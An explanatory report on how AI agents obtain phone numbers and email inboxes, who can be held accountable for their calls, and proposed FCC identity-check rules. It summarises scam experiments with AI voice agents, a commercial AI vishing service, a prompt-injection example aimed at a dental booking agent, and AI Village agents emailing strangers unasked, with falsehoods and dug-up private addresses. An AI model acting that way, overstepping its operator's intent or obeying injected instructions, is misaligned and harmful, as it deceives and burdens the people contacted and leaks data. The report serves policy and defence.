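# Accountability rules for AI agents with public phone numbers and email inboxes

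## How AI agents come to hold phone numbers and inboxes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions such as calling, texting or emailing people. Since 2025, a small industry has grown up to sell phone numbers and email addresses for agents to use as their own. An agent with a number or an inbox can contact, and be contacted by, anyone with a phone or an email address.

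Accountability rules are the laws, technical standards and contract terms that tie an agent's conduct to its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. Few mention agents. Legislators, regulators and phone companies wrote most of the rules for telemarketers, bulk mailers and the companies that carry their traffic. How well the rules fit agents depends a good deal on who issues the number or inbox and what the companies handling a call or email know about one another.

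### Own and borrowed accounts

The older way to give an agent email is to let it read and send messages from a person's mailbox as that person. Perera writes in *Can an AI agent have its own email address?*, a post on the site of the inbox company AgentMail, that every act then looks like the mailbox owner's, and that the mail host may notice the automation and lock the account. A shared address such as ops@company.com avoids the impersonation but mixes the history and reputation of everyone who uses it. The alternative is to give each agent its own address and message history. Nylas (2026), which launched such a product in beta on 16 April, offers it to agents that need their own identity "instead of access to a human's inbox".

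Telephony shows a similar progression. Meta's Muse assistant calls US businesses for paying subscribers. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) mentions booking appointments and waiting on hold, and *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) compares it with a similar feature on Google's Pixel phones. These assistants make outgoing calls. Cue, an app from the start-up Manus, goes further by giving each agent its own email address, phone number and wallet, and the agent can take the user's calls and leave a summary (Constantin, 2026, *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email*).

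The operator has exclusive use of a phone number for as long as the subscription lasts, but does not own it. Twinline, a small phone service, tells its users that the numbers it manages remain the property of Twilio, a large company that sells phone and messaging service to software developers. AgentPhone, which sells numbers to agents, warns that a number returns to the carrier's pool once the customer gives it up. The same number may then go to someone else, so a complaint that gives a number but no date may point to the wrong party.

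The most common reason for wanting an account of this kind is to receive verification codes. The founders of Inkbox, another supplier, explain in Y Combinator's *Inkbox* that they had been building agents to operate websites, and that every login required a confirmation email or a one-time code. An agent with its own inbox can fill in the sign-up form, read the code when it arrives and continue without a person's help. Some sellers offer only a way to receive codes. SV Number, for example, rents agents temporary numbers that receive codes by text, according to its press release in IT Business Net's *SV Number gives AI agents phone numbers to receive SMS verification codes* (2026). Websites ask for these codes partly to check that there is a reachable person behind each account, and a number that software rents for a single message gives them very little assurance of that.

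Operators also want people to be able to reply to their agents. Inkbox's documentation includes a sample voicemail in which an AI agent says, "Hi, this is Ava calling about your appointment. Please call us back." The request makes sense only if the number still works an hour later and reaches the same agent. AgentPhone suggests other uses, including returning missed calls, chasing shipments and answering unknown callers for the user.

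Perera argues that separate inboxes let a company see which of its agents did what, and cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security firm Aembit in which 68% of organisations said they could not reliably tell agent activity from human activity. AgentMail sells inboxes and so has a commercial interest in this argument. The point is sound, but the records belong to the operator and the supplier, and a stranger who receives the agent's email sees only an address. When an agent uses a person's mailbox, the recipient may know that person or can look them up, but the only link between an agent's own inbox and a person may be in the supplier's files. Perera writes that a supplier can tie the inbox to a human owner, which implies that this step is optional.

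### What the issuing platforms sell

An issuing platform is a company that gives agents phone numbers or inboxes, often by reselling the service of a phone carrier or mail host. AgentMail, which launched in August 2025, is the best documented. Its founders complain in Y Combinator's *AgentMail* that Gmail gives software no way to create new inboxes, charges a monthly fee for each one and restricts how much each may send. AgentMail creates an inbox when a program sends a single request. By March 2026 it had hundreds of thousands of agent users and more than 500 business customers, according to The Next Web's *AgentMail raises $6M to give AI agents their own email inboxes* (2026). Those customers run agents that chase loan payments, negotiate with vendors and sort out delayed freight. Gmail's restrictions also limited bulk mail, and when an operator moves to an issuing platform, the platform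 must decide how much of that limit to keep.

AgentPhone provides AI agents with phone numbers, as AgentMail provides them with email addresses. Its founders say in Y Combinator's *AgentPhone* that agents without a phone number "lack identity". A US or Canadian number that can make and receive calls and texts costs $3 a month, and an account can hold ten numbers before the customer has to ask for more. AgentPhone also offers a language model that generates the agent's side of the conversation, so the customer only has to write a paragraph of instructions.

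Inkbox offers AI agents email and phone access through one service. One request creates an identity with a mailbox and a public internet address, and a second adds a local phone number. Larger firms have also begun offering agents several channels. Move the Needle's *Bird.com opens its communications network to AI agents* (2026) describes how Bird, formerly MessageBird, opened its email, messaging and voice services to agents in September 2026 but left customers to obtain consent and honour opt-outs.

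Nylas supplies mailboxes and calendars, normally on a domain that the customer controls. It advertises an agent's mailbox as "indistinguishable from a human-operated account to anyone interacting with it". Recipients therefore cannot tell from the account whether a person or a program is writing, and any clue has to come from the message or from a rule that requires one. Nylas also invites customers to think of the agent as "accountable for its own interactions". However, a mailbox cannot pay a fine or answer a complaint, so accountability depends on being able to find the operator.

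### A dental practice and its booking agent

An imaginary dental practice has a booking agent with one US phone number and one email address. The agent makes about 60 calls a day to confirm appointments, move them and fill cancellations. It also answers anyone who calls or writes, mostly patients but also salespeople, people who misdialed and others who found the number on the practice's website.

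This is an ordinary use of a phone agent. LiveKit, which sells phone numbers for voice agents, lists front-desk and appointment work among their uses and names healthcare among the industries that still depend on calls. The call volume is also small. AgentPhone puts a typical call at between 20 seconds and two minutes, so the practice's 60 outgoing calls would take two hours at most. Bland AI's *Agent Phone Plan* offers autonomous agents a plan that costs $19.99 a month after the first month and handles one call at a time. It allows 1,000 call minutes a day, of which the practice would use at most about an eighth.

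### The path of a call

Suppose the agent calls a patient to move Thursday's appointment, through a platform that works as AgentPhone does. The practice's software sends the platform the patient's number and instructions for the call. The platform's model holds the conversation, and the platform keeps a transcript. The company running the platform therefore has a record of the instructions and the whole conversation, but it may know much less about the practice itself. AgentPhone, for example, opens an account once a human has passed on a six-digit code that the company emails to them.

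Few platforms own a telephone network. Perera, in *Every AI agent that signs up for Telnyx gets an inbox*, writes that most providers "rent the network they run on" and presents Telnyx, a carrier with its own network, as an exception. So the platform hands the call to a company such as Twilio or Telnyx, whose customer is the platform, not the dentist. Twilio holds the platform responsible for its users' conduct and may suspend the platform if one of them breaks the rules. Software vendors that set up sub-accounts give Twilio contact and account details, so Twilio may have the practice's name on file, supplied by the vendor.

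The phone company that puts the call onto the public network is the originating provider. This may be Twilio or Telnyx, or another company acting for them. Intermediate providers pass the call along. Each sees the calling and called numbers and knows the company on either side of it, but usually knows nothing about the practice. The terminating provider delivers the call to the patient, its subscriber. It knows which company handed it the call and sees the caller ID, which a phone company earlier in the chain sometimes vouches for with a digital signature. The patient sees a number, perhaps with a name, and hears a voice.

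Companies further along the call's path thus know less about the operator, and the person the call disturbs knows the least. If the voice gives no name or a false one, an investigator starting from the patient has to trace the call back through each company in turn until one can identify the practice.

When a stranger calls the agent, the caller's phone company originates the call, the platform's carrier delivers it, and the platform's model answers. The agent has only the displayed number and a voice to identify the caller, who may have falsified the number, a practice known as spoofing.

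### The path of an email

Email involves fewer companies. To use its own domain with Nylas, the practice publishes entries in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names. These entries show that the practice controls the domain and direct incoming mail to Nylas. When the agent writes to a patient, its software passes the text to Nylas. Ordinarily, a sending server then looks up the patient's mail host in the same directory and delivers the message directly, without a chain of carriers. Nylas knows its customer and the contents of the message. The patient's host knows which server connected to it and which domain is given as the sender's, and can check that domain against the directory.

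If the operator brings its own domain, the patient sees an address ending in the practice's domain, which reveals more than any phone number does. Nylas also provides trial addresses under its own domain, and an agent that signs up to Inkbox gets an address like sales-agent-a1b2c3@inkboxmail.com. The patient can learn the platform's name from such an address, but nothing about the dentist.

### Resale

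The chain can be longer at the operator's end. A dentist, for example, would probably buy an agent from a firm that makes practice-management software rather than from a platform built for programmers. In the arrangement Nylas describes for email, a software company runs one Nylas application and creates an agent mailbox for each client on that client's domain. In telephony, the software company Gorgias tells customers that Twilio creates and hosts the numbers they set up in Gorgias, and that Twilio's terms apply to them too. BubblyPhone, a phone service for agents, names Telnyx as its carrier in its *Privacy Policy*. Another company may be involved below that level, since Twilio reserves the right in its *Service and Country Specific Requirements Change Log* to provide its services together with unaffiliated firms.

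The dentist's call might pass through the software firm, the issuing platform, Twilio and an outside carrier before it reaches the public network. If a rule required each company to know its own customer, all four could comply even if the carrier didn't know who the dentist was.

Telnyx (2026) also resells email inboxes run by AgentMail. It puts its own name on them and gives them to agents that sign themselves up without an inbox. Text messaging also involves a central registry of senders, which US wireless carriers consult. AgentMessage, a texting platform, files the registration for its customers and tells them they will only ever deal with AgentMessage.

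Long chains of intermediaries are common but not technically necessary. Nous Research's *Telephony* describes an optional add-on that lets the company's Hermes agent search for a Twilio number, buy it and keep it for later sessions. The agent's operator deals directly with Twilio, so there is no issuing platform in between to monitor what the agent does with the number.

### Testing a rule

Three questions serve to test any rule for agents like the dentist's:

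1. Can anyone identify the agent's operator?
2. Can anyone attribute a given call or message to that operator?
3. Can anyone limit the amount of contact?

A platform may know who its customer is and still be unable to show that the customer made a particular call, because someone else spoofed the number or held it the month before. Sending limits can work without identifying anyone. AgentMail lets an inbox send ten emails a day until a human verifies it, according to The Next Web. That cap applies even when nobody knows who the operator is, but it doesn't help recipients find out.

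Rules for telemarketers could more or less stop at the first three questions, because an autodialler doesn't process what people say to it. An agent that answers its phone and reads its email raises a fourth question, which is whether anyone can protect it. The danger peculiar to agents is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text or speech that it should treat only as content. For example, an email to the practice might look like a request for a check-up but contain a line telling the agent to forward tomorrow's appointment list. If the agent complies, it leaks the patients' names in a message that comes from the practice's own address and looks genuine.

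## What misuse the rules have to deal with

The dental practice example illustrates three kinds of misuse. A stranger could rent a number and have another agent call patients in the practice's name to ask for their card details. The practice itself could have its agent call every patient each week about teeth whitening. Or the agent, whose only task was to fill Thursday's cancellations, could look up people who have never been patients and email them.

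The impostor who steals card numbers won't give a real name, admit that the caller is an AI or honour a request to stop calling, so rules against fraud have to work through the companies that issue numbers and carry calls. The practice with the whitening offer is easy to find and has a business to lose, so rules on consent, opt-outs and volume can bind it directly. When the agent emails strangers unasked, the operator is just as easy to find but never decided to contact those people. Much then depends on what the agent is able to send and who is responsible for what it sends.

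These categories overlap. Some deception is meant to sway votes rather than take money, as in the 2024 New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. A sales agent that passes for a person falls somewhere between fraud and nuisance.

### Fraud in experiments

In an early study, *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an agent could complete the steps of a scam while talking to someone. They built voice agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had them attempt five scams, five times each. The scams included a bank transfer, the theft of email and social media logins, and a call from a fake tax official asking for gift cards. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached its goal on the real website or app. The agents succeeded in nine of the 25 runs (36%), with rates of 20% to 60% for individual scams. A successful scam cost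 less than $0.75 on average and took about three minutes at most.

Fang and colleagues played the victim themselves and acted credulous, so their test did not measure how well the agents could persuade people. Many of the failures came from misheard usernames or passwords, and others from the complexity of the bank's website. The researchers expected later agents to do better. Their figures are for a 2024 model, and models have improved a great deal since.

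*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, 2024) reports another experiment, in which AI callers spoke live by phone with 240 people outside the research team. The participants played employees with access to a fictitious company's sensitive information. Many disclosed some of it, including people who had been warned about such calls. The system used commercial components, including Twilio's phone service. But the participants had nothing to lose by giving away a fictitious company's secrets.

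*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, July 2026) provides the fullest evidence on persuasion. It studied voice phishing, or vishing, in which a caller talks the victim into giving up money or information. The researchers recruited 4,100 people representative of US adults who use the internet and randomly assigned them to 37 conditions. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller on qualities such as trustworthiness and persuasiveness, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The five scam scenarios were a problem with a MasterCard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. The voices came from Meta's Llama Full Duplex, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Sesame, Play.AI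 and ElevenLabs, with human recordings for comparison.

Across the five scenarios, 16.5% of participants said that they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36%, for the call from a sister in distress, which used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs. The odds of compliance for that call were 5.3 times those for the MasterCard call, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for the MasterCard call. The donation and grandmother stories had about three times the MasterCard odds, while the Gmail call did no better than the MasterCard one. Human callers also did well with the emotional stories, reaching 33% with the donation request and 24% with the grandmother story, so the story seems to have mattered at least as much as the caller.

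In neutral recordings with no scam in them, participants rated Sesame's voice as human-like as a real person's. The best predictor of compliance among the factors measured was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether or not they thought it was an AI. They correctly identified about 70% of AI voices, but they also mistook most human voices for AI, recognising only 24% to 46% as human. Much of their apparent skill was general suspicion, and frequent users of AI did no better than people who never used it. A rule that relies on people to notice that a caller is an AI would therefore protect them poorly.

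These rates may not carry over to real calls. Participants knew they were in a study, had no money at risk and could not question the caller. They all received the whole message, whereas many real targets never pick up or hang up at once. The 16.5% includes everyone who was merely unsure. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each condition had about 110 people, so the 36% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The survey recordings also could not imitate each participant's own sister. A clone of her voice might persuade far more people, or a phrase she wouldn't use might give it away. The study is better evidence of which stories work, and of how AI voices compare with human ones, than of how many people would lose money. Four of its eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the models tested.

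Heiding and colleagues think the main danger is that AI makes scam calls cheaper. They estimate that a fraudster who paid callers US wages would lose $27 an hour, while an AI caller would earn $1 to $3 an hour with Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs and lose money with the other three. Building the system would cost about $16,120 in an engineer's time, and one line would have to call nonstop for 226 to 655 days to earn that back.

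That thin margin depends on volume. Under the daily limit on Bland AI's plan for agents, the fastest of the three systems would need about 325 days, but a fraudster with ten such accounts would need only about a month. So a cap on each account does little against fraud unless the company that sets it can tell when one person has opened several.

Email scams need no voice or live conversation, and the estimated profit gain from AI is larger for them than for phone scams. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared AI-written phishing emails with emails by human experts, AI drafts that a person had improved, and ordinary scam emails from online databases. Its economic analysis found that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

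In many frauds, the scammer sends friendly messages for weeks before mentioning money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent at that stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with a human and an AI agent, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

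However, the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so part of the gap may come from the apps. The human partners had six hours of training, chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, and lacked a real scammer's experience and desperation. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which no real target has to do, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The experiment shows that an AI agent can hold a stranger's trust for a week, but it was too small, and the two requests too different, to show by how much an AI outperforms a person.

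### Fraud by real criminals

People who work in scams describe less automation than the experiments showed was possible. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people in the romance-baiting business, in which gangs build an online relationship with a victim and then steer them into a fake investment. Most were low-level workers from compounds in Southeast Asia, predominantly survivors of trafficking. Everyone in the 34 interviews that covered AI, held from late 2024 into 2025, reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in messages to translate them, improve the tone or draft a reply. Some gangs were trying out AI-written opening messages or having one worker run several chats at once with AI help.

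None of the insiders reported an AI that ran the trust-building stage or the whole scam without people. They said the main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. Heiding's comparison with US wages therefore leaves out the labour that much of this industry uses. Heiding has replied that, in the earlier work on email, AI was more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. But that work covered short emails, and a romance scam takes weeks of conversation. Scam operators have a clear incentive to automate, since 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar did the opening and trust-building work. The interviews ended in 2025, and prices may have changed since then.

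Much of the evidence on phone fraud comes from honeypots, which are sets of phone lines that researchers keep to receive unsolicited calls. *Robocalls* (2026) describes one with up to 66,606 lines that received 1,481,201 such calls over 11 months. Most calling campaigns rarely reused a number, yet two Social Security scams went on for months. A corpus of 10,211 scam and spam calls from August 2026 also documents disposable numbers, along with recycled scripts.

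Blocking a number after a complaint does little if the caller has already discarded it. A new number costs only a few dollars, so the better target is the customer who keeps renting them. Callers keep their scripts longer than their numbers, so the honeypot researchers could use audio fingerprinting, which matches recordings by their sound, to help sort the calls they had collected. That method would work less well on an agent that words each call differently.

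Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a complete criminal service for such calls that came to light in April 2026. Its sellers offer it on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The $4,000 is about a quarter of what Heiding and colleagues budget for building a system from scratch. The target receives an email that looks like a security alert from a well-known company and contains a phone number. When the target calls, an AI agent or a human poses as the company's support staff and tries to obtain login details. ATHR comes with ready-made pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and Coinbase, and one person can run several campaigns at once without trained callers.

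Rules written for robocalls deal with the party that dials, but in this kind of fraud the victim calls the fraudster. A platform that checks only outgoing calls would therefore miss it. The email carries no malicious link or attachment, and Abnormal AI reports that such messages often pass the standard checks on a sender's domain. To an inbox company, the email may look like a short notice, and to a phone company, the calls may look like traffic to a busy support line.

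The amount of harm ATHR has done is unknown. A screenshot of its control panel shows 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, but this doesn't prove that the sessions involved real victims. Abnormal AI, which sells protection against such attacks, gives no number of victims. Its report is good evidence that criminals can buy automated phone fraud as a finished product, but it provides little evidence of how many do.

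Consumer surveys report far more. The call-screening company Hiya surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries in December 2025 and January 2026, and nearly a third said they had received a scam call with an AI imitation of a voice they trusted, according to Telecompetitor. Few people can check whether a caller's voice was AI. The true share could be much lower, since the participants in Heiding's experiment took most human voices for AI, or higher, if people fail to notice the better imitations.

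### Unwanted mass contact

Fraud is only part of what reaches people's phones. According to SecureWorld's *52.5B Robocalls in 2025*, scam and telemarketing calls together came to roughly 2.3 billion in December 2025, a little over half the year's monthly average for all robocalls. The call-blocking company Nomorobo keeps a honeypot of 300,000 formerly disused lines. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) reports 75.9 million calls to those lines in 2025, or about 250 per line, and separates scams from spam, which it defines as unwanted sales calls.

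A recording of a sales call does not always show whether the call was lawful, because that depends largely on whether the person called had agreed to it. A honeypot number has no user who can confirm this. Some of Nomorobo's numbers may once have belonged to people who agreed to hear from a business, which kept calling after they gave up the number. When numbers pass between agents, the new holder will likewise receive calls meant for the old one, and an agent's own list of consenting patients will go out of date.

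Labour used to limit how often an honest business bothered people. If a dental practice wanted to phone 3,000 patients about a whitening offer, at one minute each, the calls would take a receptionist 50 hours of work. An AI agent on Bland AI's plan could finish them in three days and start again the following week. Recorded messages removed the labour limit long ago, but people recognise a recording and hang up. An agent can answer questions and keep them on the line longer.

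An AI agent can also do some things better than a recording, such as understanding "please stop calling" however a patient phrases it, stating which practice it is calling for and passing a complaint to a person. The operator decides whether it does these things, and perhaps nobody else checks on a network like Bird's, which leaves consent and opt-outs to its customers.

People get calls from many operators, each of which may consider its own calls few and reasonable. US consumers in the Hiya survey received an average of ten unwanted calls a week, and Telecompetitor reports Hiya's view that this volume has led many to ignore unfamiliar numbers. This also hurts dentists, because patients who no longer answer strangers will miss calls about their appointments. Hiya sells a remedy for unwanted calls, but the effect it describes is plausible. That effect gives honest operators a reason to accept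 limits that also bind their competitors.

### Contact the operator did not intend

The best-documented cases of agents writing to strangers unasked come from AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage. The project gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and a shared chat, sets them open-ended goals, and publishes what they do.

In the autumn of 2025 the agents' goals included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. They built a game and a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, then began promoting both. Tekofsky writes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that within two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained falsehoods. The charity Heifer International had declined the benefits tool, yet agents told other organisations that Heifer had validated it and was using it.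 The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

For the week of 22 December, Sage gave its agents the goal to "do random acts of kindness". It asked them to be kind to a variety of people and to confirm that each person appreciated it, but its instructions did not mention email. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you messages, mostly to software developers and educators, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). One agent worked out how to find email addresses that developers had kept off their public profiles. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied only "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not kind.

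That account is an AI-written summary of the project's records and carries a warning about possible errors. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, had complained furiously about a thank-you email he received on Christmas Day. Willison (2025), a programmer, independently checked this part of the account in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. He downloaded the published logs and reconstructed how an agent had found Pike's address, written the message over several sessions and sent it. No person approved the email before it was sent.

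Adam Binksmith, whom Gizmodo identifies as Sage's director, said in a public reply to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that Sage had now told them not to send unsolicited email. He conceded that Sage should probably have done this when the agents first wrote to charities. Sage then also barred them from commenting on or contributing to other people's projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

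Nobody at Sage chose to write to Pike, but Sage had supplied the email accounts, set a goal that involved strangers, and already knew what the agents had done in the autumn. The first batch of emails might count as an accident, but by December Sage could have foreseen the second. A rule that excused operators for any message they had not planned would have excused Sage both times.

Some of the anger about the email to Pike was misdirected. Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic, which makes the model but had no part in running the project. The email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", the name of the model, which many people had heard of. The signature also gave the name and web address of the operator, AI Village, which few people had heard of, and a notice that the sender was an AI system.

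Switching off the agents' email accounts might not have stopped them because, as Willison points out, an agent with free use of a web browser could register for a free account elsewhere. Services that let agents sign themselves up for an inbox make this even easier. A platform's limits hold even if an agent ignores its operator's instructions, but unlike the instructions, they apply only on that platform.

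These episodes were small. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, and a few hundred messages are very few compared with the volume of ordinary spam. We know about them in detail only because Sage publishes its logs. A company whose sales agent behaved the same way would have good reason not to disclose it. *Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study, found related failures in its eleven cases, including agents that misrepresented what people wanted and passed libellous claims to other agents.

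The email Pike received came from an address at agentvillage.org, and anyone who looked up that domain would find the project. If the agent had written from a shared domain such as Inkbox's, Pike could have complained only to the inbox company, which would have needed to know who its customer was.

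## Checking who the customer is before issuing a number or inbox

Unlike Rob Pike, a patient who gets a scam call from a rented number has no domain name to look up. An investigator can identify the caller only if a company checked who the customer was before issuing the number or connecting the call. Banks call this practice "know your customer" (KYC), which also includes keeping the customer's information current. US phone companies already have a duty of this kind, and in April 2026 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed to spell out what it involves.

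### The present duty

A 2020 FCC rule requires the originating provider, the first phone company in a call's path, to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from using its network for illegal calls. The provider must know its customers and exercise due diligence over how they use its service.

The FCC let companies choose how to comply, as long as they knew their customers and their measures actually restricted illegal traffic, according to its April proposal, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). The agency added only the advice that a provider might need to investigate customers extensively if they want to make calls in high volume.

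That freedom suits an industry that includes rural phone companies serving a few thousand households and large firms like Twilio. But it means that even a careful company can't be sure its checks are good enough until a customer abuses the service. It also lets companies argue that a web form asking for a name and address counts as a check. FCC chair Brendan Carr said before the April vote that some companies "do the bare minimum" and had become complicit in illegal robocalling, CyberScoop reported.

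### What the FCC proposed in April 2026

The FCC's commissioners voted unanimously for the proposal on 30 April. It is a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency describes rules it is considering and asks for comment. The only rule text in its appendix sets a penalty of $2,500 a call. The identity checks appear as questions, so the final version could differ a good deal from the proposal.

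Every new or renewing customer would have to give a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second telephone number before getting service. The FCC asks whether to also require a date of birth, and whether to reject addresses that give little indication of where a customer is, such as virtual offices, post office boxes and mail-forwarding services.

High-volume customers would also have to state how they intend to use the service, such as for marketing or a political campaign, and give the IP address from which they will place each call. The FCC has never defined high volume and leaves providers to judge it, though at one point it suggests more calls than an individual would make from a personal account. By that standard, the dental practice probably qualifies, because its agent makes 60 calls a day. The practice could easily supply a name, an office address,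 a tax number and the receptionist's phone number. The IP address would be less useful, because the agent runs on the platform's servers and many other customers' calls may come from the same machines.

The provider would then have to verify what the customer had told it. For an ordinary customer this might mean a copy of a government identity document. For a high-volume customer the FCC suggests several kinds of evidence:

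- company formation records and proof of good standing, such as a state certificate
- confirmation that the phone number the customer gave is active and belongs to the customer
- a third party's record of the physical address
- signs of a real business, such as a website, social media account or shop front.

Some of this evidence is weaker when the customer deploys AI agents. A second phone number is cheap, and an agent can answer it. A language model can also write a plausible business website in minutes. The FCC lists warning signs that should prompt closer checks, including a newly created website, a recent email address, a template site with little information specific to the company, and payment in cryptocurrency. AI makes it easy to avoid using a template site, but it can't change a domain's age. The age of a website or email address is therefore the better signal, although honest new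 businesses will also fail that test.

The FCC asks whether providers should re-verify a customer after sign-up when traffic changes or other warning signs appear. Its examples are a US company whose calls start coming from a foreign IP address and a dormant account that suddenly sends large volumes. The provider might contact the customer, compare the details with a credit bureau's records, or ask for bank references. Providers could instead repeat the checks on a schedule, perhaps annually. Re-verification after a change in traffic seems better suited to agents, because an operator can turn an appointment agent into a sales agent by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. An annual check might not find that change until months later.

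Providers would keep the information and supporting records for four years after the customer left. The FCC chose that period to match the time limit for bringing cases over spoofing and intentional violations of the robocall law. Its list of customer details does not include the dates on which a customer held each number, which an investigator would need if the number had had more than one customer.

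Comments on the proposal were due by 25 June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Wants Phone Companies to Verify Every Customer*. The FCC appears not to have adopted it by early December, so the open-ended duty from 2020 remains in force. If the FCC does adopt the proposal, it might not take effect until six months after a separate paperwork approval, and it would apply mainly to customers who sign up or renew after that.

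### The models: bank rules and the Lingo checklist

The FCC took the idea from banking. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to combat money laundering, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. The FCC also drew on its 2024 consent decree, or settlement, with the phone company Lingo Telecom. It had found that Lingo failed to use reasonable know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and wrongly vouched for the caller ID on spoofed robocalls. Lingo agreed to follow a checklist for vetting its business customers, and the FCC's suggestions for high-volume callers repeat much of it.

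| | Bank rules | Lingo's checklist (2024) | FCC's proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity details | Name, physical address and identification number, plus date of birth for individuals | Legal business name, place of formation, business address, active phone number, employer or business registration number where applicable, name of the person acting for the customer | Name, physical address, government-issued identification number, second phone number |
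| Use of the account | Not among the minimum details | Type of goods or services offered | Intended use and IP address, for high-volume customers |
| Proof | Documents, other checks such as credit bureau data, or both | Supporting records, proof of good standing no more than six months old, evidence of commercial presence | Copy of identity document for ordinary customers, company records and similar evidence for high-volume ones |
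| Retention | Five years after the account closes | No period in the checklist | Four years after the customer leaves |

A bank may verify a new customer within a reasonable time after opening the account. The FCC is considering verification before a phone customer's first call. A phone company has more reason to be strict about timing than a bank, which can often still freeze the money if it discovers a false identity after a week. A phone company can close the account at that point, but the customer may have finished calling days earlier.

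Banks also work under much closer supervision. They must have a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits, and they must check customers against government lists of suspected terrorists. The FCC only asks whether it should require outside audits or the use of such lists, so a phone company could collect the same details as a bank and do much less with them. A bank also expects to keep a customer for years, while an agent's number earns its seller a few dollars a month, so a manual check could cost the seller more than the account brings in.

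Lingo's checklist is the more practical model for agents that contact the public on behalf of a business, because it covers things that a dentist, shop or charity already has on file. It doesn't suit an individual who wants an agent to wait on hold or screen calls. The FCC has asked what it should require from individuals who want high-volume service.

### The case against Telnyx

The FCC's dispute with the carrier Telnyx tests how much the current duty requires. In February 2025 the agency proposed to fine Telnyx nearly $4.5 million, alleging that the company had accepted some customers' names and addresses without checking them. Those customers had used false identities and made about 1,800 scam calls over Telnyx's network, posing as an FCC fraud prevention team. Some of the people they called worked for the FCC.

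Telnyx denied breaking the rule and argued that the law does not require perfection. The proposed fine is an accusation, and Telnyx owes nothing unless the FCC confirms the fine in a later order.

The FCC's wording gives some support to the argument that these checks need not be perfect. In 2020 the agency asked for measures that restrict customers' ability to make illegal calls, and a measure can do that without stopping every call. If each scam call proved that a company's checks were not "effective", phone companies would be responsible for every scam call their customers made, and how carefully they had checked those customers would make little difference.

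But the rule also requires a company to know its customers. The FCC says in its 2026 proposal that a provider breaks the rule if it fails either to know its customers or to exercise due diligence. A company that takes a false name on trust has not established who its customer is, even if the customer never makes an illegal call. A company that examined a convincing forgery could argue much more strongly that the law does not expect perfection. The case therefore depends on what Telnyx checked, but the 2020 rule did not list what it had to check. The 2026 proposal would add such a list. Requiring identity documents might not have stopped these callers, but they would have needed forged or stolen papers instead of an invented name.

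### An agent that signs itself up

On 25 June 2026, 16 months after the FCC proposed the fine, Telnyx announced a way for AI agents to open accounts without a person's help. An agent without a working mailbox first solves a disguised math problem, which is meant to admit language models and keep out simpler bots. It then creates one of the inboxes that Telnyx resells, and Telnyx sends a single-use login link there. The agent uses the link to get an API key, the credential a program needs to use Telnyx's services.

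Telnyx owns the resulting trial account and puts a limited amount of money in it. "Full KYC" applies only when the agent's owner links "a real email". The company says the trial limits the damage a malicious agent can do, so autonomous onboarding and accountability are "not in tension".

During the trial, nobody needs to know who the operator is. The email check shows only that the agent can read an inbox Telnyx has just given it, and the math problem shows only that the applicant can solve problems that language models can solve. Telnyx can tell which trial account did what, but if an account sends a scam text, the records may lead back to an anonymous agent and an account in Telnyx's own name. The limited funds cap the amount of contact from each account, though how much this protects people depends on the size of the balance and on whether one operator can open many trials. Telnyx lists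 creating new agent accounts "at scale" as a use for the system.

The design limits harm without identifying anyone, which is only part of accountability. It is still defensible. Telnyx gave up the ordinary email check, but that check was already weak because anyone with a throwaway address could pass it. Telnyx also owns the trial accounts, so it has taken on a clear share of responsibility for what happens in them.

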